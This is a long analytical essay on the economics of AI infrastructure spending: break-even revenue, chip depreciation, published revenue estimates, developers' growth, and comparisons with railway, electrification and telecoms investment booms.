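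The decline then spread, and on November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5% to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (November 2026). Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026). Another fall on December 4 left the Nasdaq slightly below its November 5 level.

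Lower share prices make it more expensive to finance capex with new shares. After a fall of 12.64%, a company has to sell about 14% more shares to raise the same amount. Lower prices also reduce the value of the stakes that suppliers and AI developers hold or sell, which weakens circular financing. And they put pressure on managers, whose pay usually depends partly on the share price.

Bond investors reacted less strongly, at least at first. On the day Alphabet's shares fell, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, its first sale in US dollars since 2017. But Microsoft is the safest borrower of the five, so its sale is weak evidence of what Oracle or a neocloud would have paid to borrow that day.

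A fall of 12% from a record is also small compared with what AI shares had gained, and the hyperscalers could still sell shares at high prices. They announced most of their current plans before the November decline. Amazon confirmed its $220 billion budget for 2026 on October 29, and Meta had raised the bottom of its range a week earlier. The 2027 budgets will be the first they set after the decline.

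## How much revenue would repay the spending

If companies spend $1 trillion, $2 trillion and $4 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2026, 2027 and 2028, the owners of the data centres will need about $2 trillion of revenue a year for five years to break even. AI customers would have to pay roughly twice that, because AI developers have costs besides computing. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest developers by revenue, together bring in about $130 billion of revenue a year at their latest rates.

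### The break-even condition

A data centre breaks even when its yearly revenue covers depreciation, running costs and a return for the people who put up the money. Depreciation spreads the purchase price over the years in which the equipment is useful. If *K* is the amount spent, *L* the useful life in years and *r* the required yearly return, then

yearly revenue = *K*/*L* + *r* × *K*/2 + running costs

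The return applies to half of *K* because equipment that loses value steadily is worth half its purchase price on average over its life.

The three years of spending add up to $7 trillion. With a five-year life, depreciation is $1.4 trillion a year, and a 10% return adds $0.35 trillion. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the money buys 140 GW. Electricity at $70 per megawatt-hour would cost about $86 billion a year if all the sites ran at full power. Doubling that to cover staff, maintenance and insurance brings running costs to about $0.2 trillion a year.

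Developers that rent these computers have to charge their customers more than the rent, since they also pay for researchers and sales teams. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic had $11.6 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing. The last column of the table assumes that half of what customers pay goes to computing.

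| Useful life | Depreciation ($ trillion a year) | Revenue that data-centre owners need | Revenue needed from AI's customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.33 | 2.88 | 5.8 |
| 4 years | 1.75 | 2.30 | 4.6 |
| 5 years | 1.40 | 1.95 | 3.9 |
| 6 years | 1.17 | 1.72 | 3.4 |

These figures are somewhat too high because buildings and power equipment last much longer than chips. If 35% of the money goes into assets with a twenty-year life, owners need about $1.6 trillion a year in the five-year case instead of $1.95 trillion. A required return of 15% would add almost $0.2 trillion.

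AI can also pay for itself without sales of AI services. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see, and earns the money back through advertising. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside estimates that this work used about half of Meta's AI computing in mid-2025. Other companies use AI to spend less on wages or software.

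Slower growth in spending would require much less revenue. Spending on the path that Goldman Sachs' economists forecast comes to about $4.2 trillion over the three years, and customers would have to pay about $2.3 trillion a year. But if spending reached $4 trillion a year and stayed there, the revenue needed would keep rising as the stock of equipment grew. If equipment lasted five years, owners would eventually need about $5.5 trillion a year and customers would pay about $11 trillion, or 9% of world GDP in 2028.

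### How long AI chips stay useful

Companies choose the useful life of their assets for accounting purposes, within limits auditors accept. A longer life lowers yearly depreciation and raises reported profit, though the company has spent the same amount of cash.

In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry accused the hyperscalers of stretching these lives. He put the real life of the equipment at two to three years and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because the chips stay in use that long. Both had a financial interest in the dispute, since Burry had bet against Nvidia's shares and Nvidia sells the chips. The hyperscalers also disagreed with each other. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the accounting life of some servers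 from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half.

Chips can physically work for many years, so the disagreement is about how much an old chip can earn. A gigawatt of GB200 systems contains about $20 billion of hardware, which depreciates by $4 billion a year over five years. Rubin systems do about five times as much work per dollar. If competition from them cut rental prices by a factor of five, hardware that had been earning $4 billion a year would earn $0.8 billion, of which about $0.6 billion would go to electricity. The owner would still run the machines because they would earn more than their electricity cost, but would never recover the purchase price.

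So far the shortage of chips has pushed up rental prices, by about 30% between January and May 2026 according to Epoch AI. This is good evidence that chips bought in 2023 will last more than three years, but the same may not be true of chips bought in 2027. If manufacturers could make enough chips for $4 trillion of spending in 2028, the extra supply would also reduce what earlier chips can earn.

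Unlike a shortage of chips, a shortage of electricity may lead owners to replace machines that still run well, because newer ones do far more computing per megawatt.

Lenders have accepted a five-year life in at least one large deal. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that investors led by Apollo committed $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems, which Anthropic will lease for five years. If the lease repays the whole debt at an average interest rate of about 6%, Anthropic will pay about $8 billion a year. However, the chip supplier Broadcom has agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic defaults. Investors wanted 8.5% interest on the unprotected part, compared with 5.75% on most of the rest. The lenders are therefore relying mainly on Anthropic's and Broadcom's promises, and less on what a five-year-old TPU will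 be worth.

### Published estimates of the revenue needed

The largest estimate of the revenue needed comes from the consulting firm Bain. It expects annual spending on AI infrastructure to reach $1.5 trillion by 2031, according to *$6T in annual AI revenue needed to pay off data center investments* (Cooter, 2026). Bain assumes that capital spending is about 25% of revenue, so AI would have to bring in $6 trillion a year. It thinks today's consumer and business uses could bring in up to $1.8 trillion by then. The other $4.2 trillion would have to come from new markets, and Bain suggests search, autonomous vehicles, robotics and new products such as medicines.

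A year earlier, Bain & Company's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025) had put the revenue needed for 2030 at $2 trillion and the shortfall at $800 billion. The revenue Bain could identify therefore rose from $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion between the two reports, while the revenue it considered necessary tripled.

Bain's 25% ratio of capex to revenue describes a comfortably profitable business, and a company can break even with much less revenue. If capex held steady at $1.5 trillion a year and equipment lasted five years, the break-even formula would require about $4.1 trillion from customers instead of $6 trillion, which is still more than twice the revenue Bain has identified. Spending may also reach $1.5 trillion before Bain's date of 2031, since TrendForce expects nine cloud companies to spend more than that in 2027.

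The venture capitalist David Cahn has calculated a similar figure since 2023, when it was $200 billion. It rose to $600 billion in 2024 and $840 billion in 2025. Cahn (2026), in *AI’s $1.5T Question*, starts with the annual rate of data-centre revenue that Nvidia is expected to reach in the fourth quarter. He doubles it to include buildings, power and other equipment, then doubles it again so that the cloud company and the AI developer together keep a 50% margin:

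$375 billion × 2 × 2 = $1.5 trillion

Cahn's figure is the revenue that one year's capex has to bring in over its whole life, not the revenue needed every year. He puts the total for everything built since ChatGPT's release at roughly $3 trillion.

Nvidia's sales have grown since the July calculation. If data centres bring in 93% of the $130 billion that Nvidia forecasts for the current quarter, the same formula puts the required revenue at about $1.9 trillion. Cahn expects the Nvidia-based calculation to become less reliable because it leaves out rival chips such as TPUs and the rising cost of memory.

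| Method | Rule | Published result | Same rule for spending of $1, $2 and $4 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bain (Cooter) | Yearly revenue is four times yearly capex | $6 trillion a year by 2031 | $16 trillion a year in 2028 |
| Cahn | Revenue over the equipment's life is twice capex | $1.5 trillion for one year's capex | $14 trillion in all, or $2.8 trillion a year for five years |
| Break-even formula, five-year life | Depreciation, return and running costs, doubled for developers' other costs | – | $3.9 trillion a year |

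Bain's rule gives an absurd result for 2028 because it compares revenue with capex in the same year, and fast-growing companies build ahead of their sales. Cahn's rule and the break-even formula are more reasonable tests. Their results differ mainly because Cahn's 50% margin has to cover both companies' running costs and profits, whereas the break-even formula adds up the data-centre owner's costs and return, then doubles the total.

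### What companies must believe to invest this much

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, starts from the spending and works out what companies must expect. It uses a model that splits the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Jessica Wachter is a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Jonathan Wachter works at the investment firm Point72.

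In each sector, output *Y* depends on productivity *z* and capital *K*, meaning the stock of equipment and buildings:

*Y* = *z*^(2/3) × *K*^(1/3)

Each extra dollar of capital adds less output than the one before, so companies keep investing until the last dollar earns just enough to cover depreciation and the required return. For AI, the Wachters set depreciation at 25% a year, equivalent to a four-year life, and the required return at 15%. In such a model, companies want capital in proportion to its productivity, so if they think AI equipment has become twice as productive, they want twice as much of it.

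The Wachters assume that the five hyperscalers' capex of $155 billion in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment. At 25% depreciation, the companies then owned $620 billion of it. From 2024 to 2027 they will spend $2,452 billion, including the Wachters' own estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027. That money has to raise the stock to its new level and then replace a quarter of it in each of the next three years, so

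productivity gain = (2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

The 0.75 is the share of the old stock that survives the first year. The required return doesn't appear because it affects the desired stock equally before and after the boom, so the result doesn't depend on the 15% assumption.

A gain of 2.7 would raise the AI sector's output to about $2.3 trillion a year. By itself, it would make the economy about 5% larger by 2030 than it would otherwise be. The Wachters then add a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030.

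| Further booms | Probability | Added GDP by 2030 | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | $0.4 trillion |
| One | 50% | 20% | $1.2 trillion |
| Two | 25% | 58% | $3.2 trillion |

In the version of the model where companies can adjust immediately, they invest $1.7 trillion in 2028 to prepare for a boom that may not come, and $5.8 trillion in 2029 if it does. So even in a model built around sudden jumps in productivity, spending in 2028 is far below $4 trillion, although the model covers only five companies.

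Under the same formula, two more doublings of the five companies' capex, from $755 billion in 2026 to about $1.5 trillion and then $3 trillion, would imply a productivity gain of about 5.1 by 2028 instead of 2.7. Managers would have to believe that AI had become nearly twice as productive as their current plans imply.

But investment only reflects what managers believe. The Wachters say the boom they infer may not have happened, and give two reasons why companies might invest too much. Managers may be caught up in a bubble, in which case customers will be unwilling to pay for more AI. They may also be in a race where each expects to win most of the market, so each company's plan looks sensible even though the plans can't all succeed. The Wachters tested this by treating each company as if it would be the sole survivor, and still found implied gains from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

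The error could go the other way if managers are cautious or hold back capacity to keep prices high. The model doesn't show which way the error runs, because it assumes that the companies as a group aren't destroying value, which is the point in dispute. Wang and Chen (2026), discussing technology booms in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, note that the internet became central to the economy, yet many internet companies of the late 1990s were worth far less than investors had paid. They argue that whether capex pays back depends on how long equipment lasts, how heavily customers use it and what they will pay.

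### What customers pay now

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47% more than in the second quarter and about 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to its prospectus, as reported by Ehsan (2026). Its run rate, an estimate of yearly revenue at the current pace, rose from about $71 billion to $81 billion in October alone. Anthropic calculates the run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding twelve months of subscriptions, so one busy month can raise it a lot. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that growth in the run rate will slow, possibly sharply.

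OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, but growth has since stalled. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months before and 20% below plan. Customers hadn't increased their spending after the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2. Landymore and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, both report that OpenAI pointed to its advertising and cybersecurity businesses as sources of future growth.

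The two companies' combined rate is $131 billion a year. It would have to triple every year for three years to reach the $3.9 trillion in the break-even example by the end of 2029. But if OpenAI and Anthropic account for only half of all AI revenue, the total would have to grow by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

The cloud companies' sales are more encouraging. Amazon's AWS grew 39% to $46 billion in the third quarter, and Google Cloud roughly doubled to $31 billion. Together, their annualized revenue was about $115 billion higher than a year earlier. Amazon and Alphabet spent $223 billion on capex in 2025. If those assets last five years, the companies need a little over $60 billion of revenue a year from them to break even. The new cloud revenue therefore appears to cover the 2025 spending comfortably, even if some of it pays for sales staff and other costs.

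Revenue will have to keep growing, because the two companies plan to spend about $420 billion in 2026. By the same formula, repaying that would take about $115 billion more in yearly revenue, roughly what they added over the past year. If their capex doubled in 2027 and again in 2028, repaying the cost of the 2028 equipment alone would take about $460 billion a year.

Some cloud revenue also comes from developers that are spending investors' money. Landymore reports that OpenAI lost $13.5 billion from operations in its latest quarter. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Ehsan notes that circular financing makes it hard to tell how much cloud demand would exist without Amazon's and Alphabet's investments in Anthropic.

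### Whether developers' growth requires spending to double

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

If both trends continued, Anthropic would be spending about $640 billion a year by the third quarter of 2028, and OpenAI would spend $450 billion in 2028. Their combined $1.1 trillion is more than half of the $1.95 trillion in revenue that data-centre owners would need after spending $7 trillion. These two customers could justify much of the build-out if they earned roughly $2 trillion a year themselves. Such growth is conceivable for Anthropic, whose sales have just grown twelvefold, but it would be extraordinary for OpenAI,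 whose sales have stopped growing.

Anthropic's signed contracts imply slower growth. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) lists $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. That averages a little over $100 billion a year, a rate Anthropic would reach by mid-2027 if its spending kept quadrupling. Anthropic can sign more contracts, but its current commitments are far below $640 billion a year.

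Fixed contracts make a revenue shortfall dangerous. Anthropic can't cancel 70% of the $630 billion in infrastructure contracts that Tully counted. In Amodei's example of a company that goes bankrupt, revenue is 20% below plan, which is also OpenAI's current shortfall. Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its share sale in November, so it could absorb a bad year. But its computing bill grew faster than its sales in the third quarter. Its revenue for each dollar spent on computing fell to about $1.70, from roughly $2.10 in the second quarter, based on Epoch AI's estimate.

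The leading developers can also outgrow the rest of the industry only for a limited time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. Adding xAI and the leading AI groups at Google and Meta probably still brings the share to less than half. The rest goes to smaller developers, advertising systems, cloud customers and AI for images, sound or biology.

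While their share is small, the two companies can grow by taking a larger part of the total. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. If the two started with 20% and kept up that difference, their share after *t* years would be

20% × (4/3)^*t*

which is about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. Epoch AI presents this as an illustration, but it matters for 2028. The world's computing power tripled even though hyperscaler capex grew only about 70%. So the leading developers could quadruple their computing every year until late 2028 without total spending doubling, as long as other users accept a shrinking share. Rising rental prices suggest that those users are already competing for chips. If they kept buying just as fast, the total would have to grow faster.

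Once developers use most of the world's supply of AI computing power, their own computing power can grow only as fast as that supply does. For it to keep quadrupling every year, total capex would have to more than double annually, even allowing for better chips. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Developers may also need less new hardware than their sales growth suggests. According to Epoch AI, the amount of work that the world's chips could do for AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If customers want that much more work at close to current prices, revenue per chip will rise and the spending will be easier to repay. But if prices fall as fast as the amount of work grows, developers could sell several times as much and earn no more.

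## Comparison with railways, electrification and telecoms

Spending of $4 trillion in 2028 would be about 3.3% of world GDP and, if the United States keeps its present share of the spending, about 6.5% of US GDP. Annual investment in American railways, electrification or telecoms probably never reached that share of US GDP. British railway investment did reach that share of Britain's GDP in the 1840s, after growth that may have been just as fast, and most of the railways' shareholders lost money.

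### Spending as a share of GDP

Spending totals from different centuries are hard to compare because prices and economies have grown. British railway companies spent £44 million in 1847, which was almost as much as the national government's whole budget but would buy little more than one megawatt of AI data centre today. Dividing spending by GDP corrects for this growth and roughly shows what share of a country's labour, materials and savings a boom takes up.

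By Goldman Sachs' estimates for 2026, 58% of AI investment takes place in the United States, where it makes up 1.8% of GDP. US GDP is therefore about $32 trillion. If it grows 5% a year in dollar terms, the same rate as in the earlier calculation for world GDP, and the United States keeps its 58%, then in 2028

share of US GDP = 0.58 × $4 trillion / $35.6 trillion ≈ 6.5%

The US portion would be $2.3 trillion, more than half of what all US businesses together were investing in 2026.

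AI spending as a percentage of US GDP depends heavily on the assumed US share of the world total. Roeloffs (2026) reports in *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* that the research firm TS Lombard puts world spending at $800 billion and thinks the United States accounts for more than 80% of it. At 80%, the US portion of $4 trillion in world spending would equal 9% of US GDP.

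Goldman Sachs economists found that investment in earlier general-purpose technologies (those that spread through the whole economy) peaked at between 2% and 5% of GDP. Five per cent of US GDP in 2028 would be about $1.8 trillion, which corresponds to $3.1 trillion of AI investment worldwide. If the recent growth trend continued, spending would reach about $3 trillion, at the top of the historical range, while $4 trillion would be well above it.

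National statistics give a lower starting point than company accounts do. Epoch AI estimates that computing infrastructure of all kinds made up 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) attributes about 0.8% of GDP to AI. *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom* (Klein, 2026) calculates that the five hyperscalers' worldwide capex in the same quarter was equivalent to about 2% of US GDP, but that figure includes building abroad and other purchases.

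To isolate AI spending, Epoch AI extended the 2015–2022 trend in computer purchases as a share of GDP and counted only the spending above it. It then added data-centre construction from the Census Bureau and its own estimate for networking equipment. The method can miss AI spending if companies have cut back on ordinary computers to pay for it. It also has no separate category for power supply. This may explain part of the gap with Goldman Sachs' 1.8%. Spending has also risen since the first quarter.

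### The Brookings paper

Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, has made the most detailed comparison with past booms. In *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), a paper for the Brookings Institution, he estimates that the United States will invest $10.3 trillion in AI infrastructure from 2025 to 2032. That would average 3.63% of GDP a year, more than any of the earlier American booms he considers.

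The central case starts with a cost of $41 billion per gigawatt and assumes that it rises 4% a year. Builders complete 183 GW by 2032 in this case, and the spending total also includes early work on another 118 GW that opens later. The case already assumes that developers never finish a further 227 GW, about 43% of the capacity considered, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms* (2026).

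For each earlier boom, Van Nieuwerburgh averages yearly investment as a share of GDP over a chosen period. The table compares the figures in Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft with the September figures, some of which come from 许's *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%*, a Chinese report on the paper.

| Boom | March 2026 draft | September 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Canals | – | 0.7% |
| US railways | 2.4% (1865–1890) | 2.2% (1870–1890) |
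| Electrification | 1.1% (1905–1925) | 0.5% |
| Interstate highways | 1.6% (1956–1973) | 1.1% (1950s) |
| Telecoms and fibre | 0.8% (1996–2003) | 1.1% (1996–2003) |
| AI (2025–2032) | 2.8% | 3.6% |

AI comes first in both drafts, but the figure for electrification halved in six months and the one for telecoms rose by more than a third. In Brookings' October interview *The $10 trillion question*, Van Nieuwerburgh acknowledged that the historical estimates don't all use the same basis. The railway figure, for example, leaves out locomotives and carriages. The AI figure is less sensitive to assumptions about the economy. He said the average would still be around 3% if real GDP grew 4% a year instead of 2%.

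The length of each period also affects the ranking. Van Nieuwerburgh averages railways over two decades, including slumps, and AI over eight years of expected boom. Railway investment exceeded 4% of GDP in some years, so an eight-year average around its peak would be closer to the AI figure and might exceed it.

Even this record-breaking forecast doesn't imply spending of $4 trillion in 2028. If US spending that year equalled the eight-year average of 3.63% of GDP, it would be $1.3 trillion. Worldwide spending would then be about $2.2 trillion, assuming a US share of 58%. Spending in 2028 could be above the average, but it would have to be 1.8 times the average to reach $4 trillion.

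### How earlier booms grew and ended

#### British railways in the 1840s

Private investors paid for almost all of Victorian Britain's railway network. Companies needed Parliament's approval for each line because they had to force landowners to sell, so the mileage Parliament approved is a good record of how much they hoped to build. It rose from 91 miles in 1843 to 4,538 in 1846, according to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010) by Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota who studies technology bubbles.

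Construction followed a year or more later. Railway investment peaked in 1847 at about 7% of GDP, equivalent to more than $1 trillion in the US economy of 2010. This was more than twice Britain's military spending.

*The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) gives the miles in service and the average construction cost per mile for each year. Multiplying the two gives the approximate cost of the whole network, and the last column shows how much that cost rose from the year before.

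| Year | Miles approved | Miles in service | Cost of the network (£ million) | Increase (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 805 | 2,240 | 80 | |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 2,536 | 89 | 9 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 3,142 | 100 | 11 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 3,945 | 125 | 25 |
| 1848 | | 5,127 | 175 | 50 |
| 1849 | | 5,996 | 211 | 36 |
| 1850 | 8 | 6,621 | 233 | 22 |
| 1851 | | 6,890 | 242 | 9 |

On this measure, additions to the network grew by a factor of 4.5 between 1846 and 1848, from a base of roughly 2% of GDP. However, the average cost per mile fell in 1846, which probably makes that year's addition look too small, and the miles opened each year only doubled over the same period. Companies also paid for lines before opening them, so spending rose earlier than the last column shows. Only 91 miles were approved in 1843, so companies can't have had much new to build in 1844, but in 1847 they spent £44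 million. A fourfold rise in two years is quite likely, though this series is too rough to confirm it.

The railway boom ended because the new lines cost too much and earned too little. Promoters had promised construction costs of about £20,000 a mile, but actual costs were 50% to 100% higher. They had promised yearly revenue of £2,000 a mile, but the new lines mostly brought in £1,000 to £1,500. From 1844 to 1851 the network tripled in length while its total revenue only doubled. Railway shares fell 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849.

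Spending on Britain's railways kept rising for two years after railway share prices peaked. It was still higher in 1850 than in any year before 1845, because companies had already spent so much that finishing a line for a poor return seemed better than abandoning it. The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 therefore doesn't rule out much higher spending in 2028. But the railway companies were building lines that Parliament had already approved, whereas companies haven't yet decided to spend most of the $4 trillion.

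#### US railways

Estimates of the American boom are less precise. Fishlow notes in *Productivity and Technological Change in the Railroad Sector, 1840–1910* that mileage in operation is the only continuous railway series before the 1880s. Historians must reconstruct investment from that and other partial records, so a two-year growth factor for the early 1870s would be mostly guesswork.

Ahamed (2026), in *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, puts the railway boom of the 1870s at 2% to 3% of GDP. It ended in the Panic of 1873, after a financial crisis in Europe led investors there to sell their American railway bonds. Railway building later recovered under fewer owners. By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of US railway mileage, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*.

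The railways depended on bonds, and the panic of 1873 showed that lenders can withdraw for reasons unrelated to the technology. AI companies could face a similar risk in 2028, when they would have to raise $2.6 trillion to $2.9 trillion from outside sources.

#### Electrification and telecoms

Electrification was slower, with spending averaging 0.5% to 1.1% of GDP over two decades. That makes a jump from 1% to 4% unlikely, though it doesn't rule out a brief one. Utilities kept investing heavily through the 1920s until the Great Depression, which bankrupted some of the most indebted.

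The telecoms boom has much better data. US telecoms service companies increased their capex from $47 billion in 1995 to a peak of $121 billion in 2000, or from about 0.6% of GDP to 1.2%. That is growth of 21% a year, or a factor of about 1.5 every two years. Spending grew by a factor of only 2.6 over the five years, so it almost certainly didn't quadruple in any two of them.

Telecoms companies had built far more than they could use. In 2002, the year WorldCom went bankrupt, only 2.7% of fibre-optic lines were in use. Telecoms capex peaked in the same year as technology shares, whereas in Britain's railway boom it peaked two years after shares did.

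| Boom | Highest yearly share of GDP | Fastest two-year growth factor | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | About 7% | Perhaps 4.5 | High costs and low revenue on new lines |
| US railways, 1870s | Above 4% in some years of 1870–1890 | Unknown | Panic of 1873 |
| US electrification | Unknown | Unknown, probably well below 4 | Great Depression |
| US telecoms, 1996–2001 | About 1.2% | About 1.5 | Too much capacity, then bankruptcies |
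| AI, if spending reaches $4 trillion in 2028 | 6.5% of US GDP | 4 | – |

British railway spending is the only one of the four that may have quadrupled in two years from a base anywhere near 1% of GDP. AI spending has already grown faster, but from a much smaller base. The hyperscalers' capex exceeded its 2022 level by $82 billion in 2024, about 0.3% of US GDP, and by $618 billion in 2026, 7.5 times as much.

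### The claim that internet traffic doubled every hundred days

Many of the companies that laid fibre in the late 1990s believed that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days. Executives at UUNET, the internet division of WorldCom, promoted the idea, and a US Commerce Department report repeated it in 1998. Doubling every hundred days means growing by a factor of

2^(365/100) ≈ 12.6

each year. Odlyzko, who then worked at the telephone company AT&T, checked the claim with his colleague Kerry Coffman by collecting what data they could from individual networks. They found that traffic was roughly doubling every year, which is fast but nowhere near a factor of 12.6.

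Over three years, traffic grows about 2,000-fold if it doubles every hundred days, but only eightfold if it doubles every year. A company that planned its network for the faster rate would build about 250 times too much capacity if traffic grew at the slower one.

The claim was roughly true for a while in 1995 and 1996, when large numbers of people were going online for the first time. People kept repeating it after growth slowed, and outsiders couldn't easily correct them because the public network that used to publish traffic statistics had closed in 1995 and its commercial successors kept their figures private. Engineers had also learned to send much more data through each fibre, so even traffic that doubled every year needed far fewer new cables than investors expected.

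Railway investors made a similar mistake, though they had better information. Odlyzko argues that trustworthy figures available in the 1840s showed that demand for travel couldn't support the planned lines, and that investors ignored them for years. (Some economists disagree that investors were deluded, because share prices followed dividends and growth fairly closely.)

AI capex is much easier to check than internet traffic was, because the hyperscalers publish accounts every quarter. An investor who extrapolates growth of 70% a year is therefore starting from a real figure. Future demand is harder to verify. Huang says demand for Nvidia's chips is growing 100% a year, but his company sells those chips, much as UUNET sold network capacity when it made its claim about traffic. Nvidia's sales have doubled, which makes his claim more credible than UUNET's. However, demand measured during a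 shortage may include orders that customers would cancel if chips became plentiful.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

Four or five booms are too few to estimate odds from, and people remember them because they were large. An estimate of how often spending quadruples from 1% of GDP should cover every technology that reached 1%, including those that levelled off there and attracted little attention. Counting the ones that levelled off would probably make a fourfold rise look rarer.

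The usual list leaves out some very large booms. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) describes a British mania that added about as much track as the one in the 1840s, yet few people have heard of it. Choosing booms that ended in famous crashes also makes it seem that all booms end that way. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) gives a counterexample, the British railway mania of the 1830s, which was about half the size of the 1840s one and looked just as reckless, but made money for its investors. Its success also encouraged investors in the 1840s to dismiss the sceptics, who had been wrong before.

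AI equipment wears out or becomes obsolete much faster than railways do. Maintaining a stock of equipment worth 10% of GDP costs 2% of GDP a year if it lasts five years, but only 0.2% if it lasts fifty. A given share of GDP therefore buys less lasting capacity in AI than it did in railways. The need to keep replacing equipment could stop AI capex from falling as far as railway investment did once the network was complete. But if the boom collapsed, much less of value would remain ten years later than with railways.

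Railway building also relied mostly on local labour. The United States imports a large share of its AI hardware, so spending 6.5% of GDP on AI infrastructure would put less strain on its own workers and factories than the same share did in Britain in 1847. More of the strain would fall on chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea. The share of world GDP, 3.3%, is a better guide to the total burden, but no comparable world figures exist for the earlier booms.

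The sources of money differ too. Thousands of individuals put their savings into British railways, and governments helped pay for railways in most other countries, including the United States. Five very profitable companies pay for most of the AI build-out, and until 2026 they could do so from their own cash flow. They can keep spending through a fall in share prices that would have stopped a Victorian railway promoter. But if two or three of them cut their budgets in the same year, as Amazon and Meta did in 2023, total spending could stop growing immediately.
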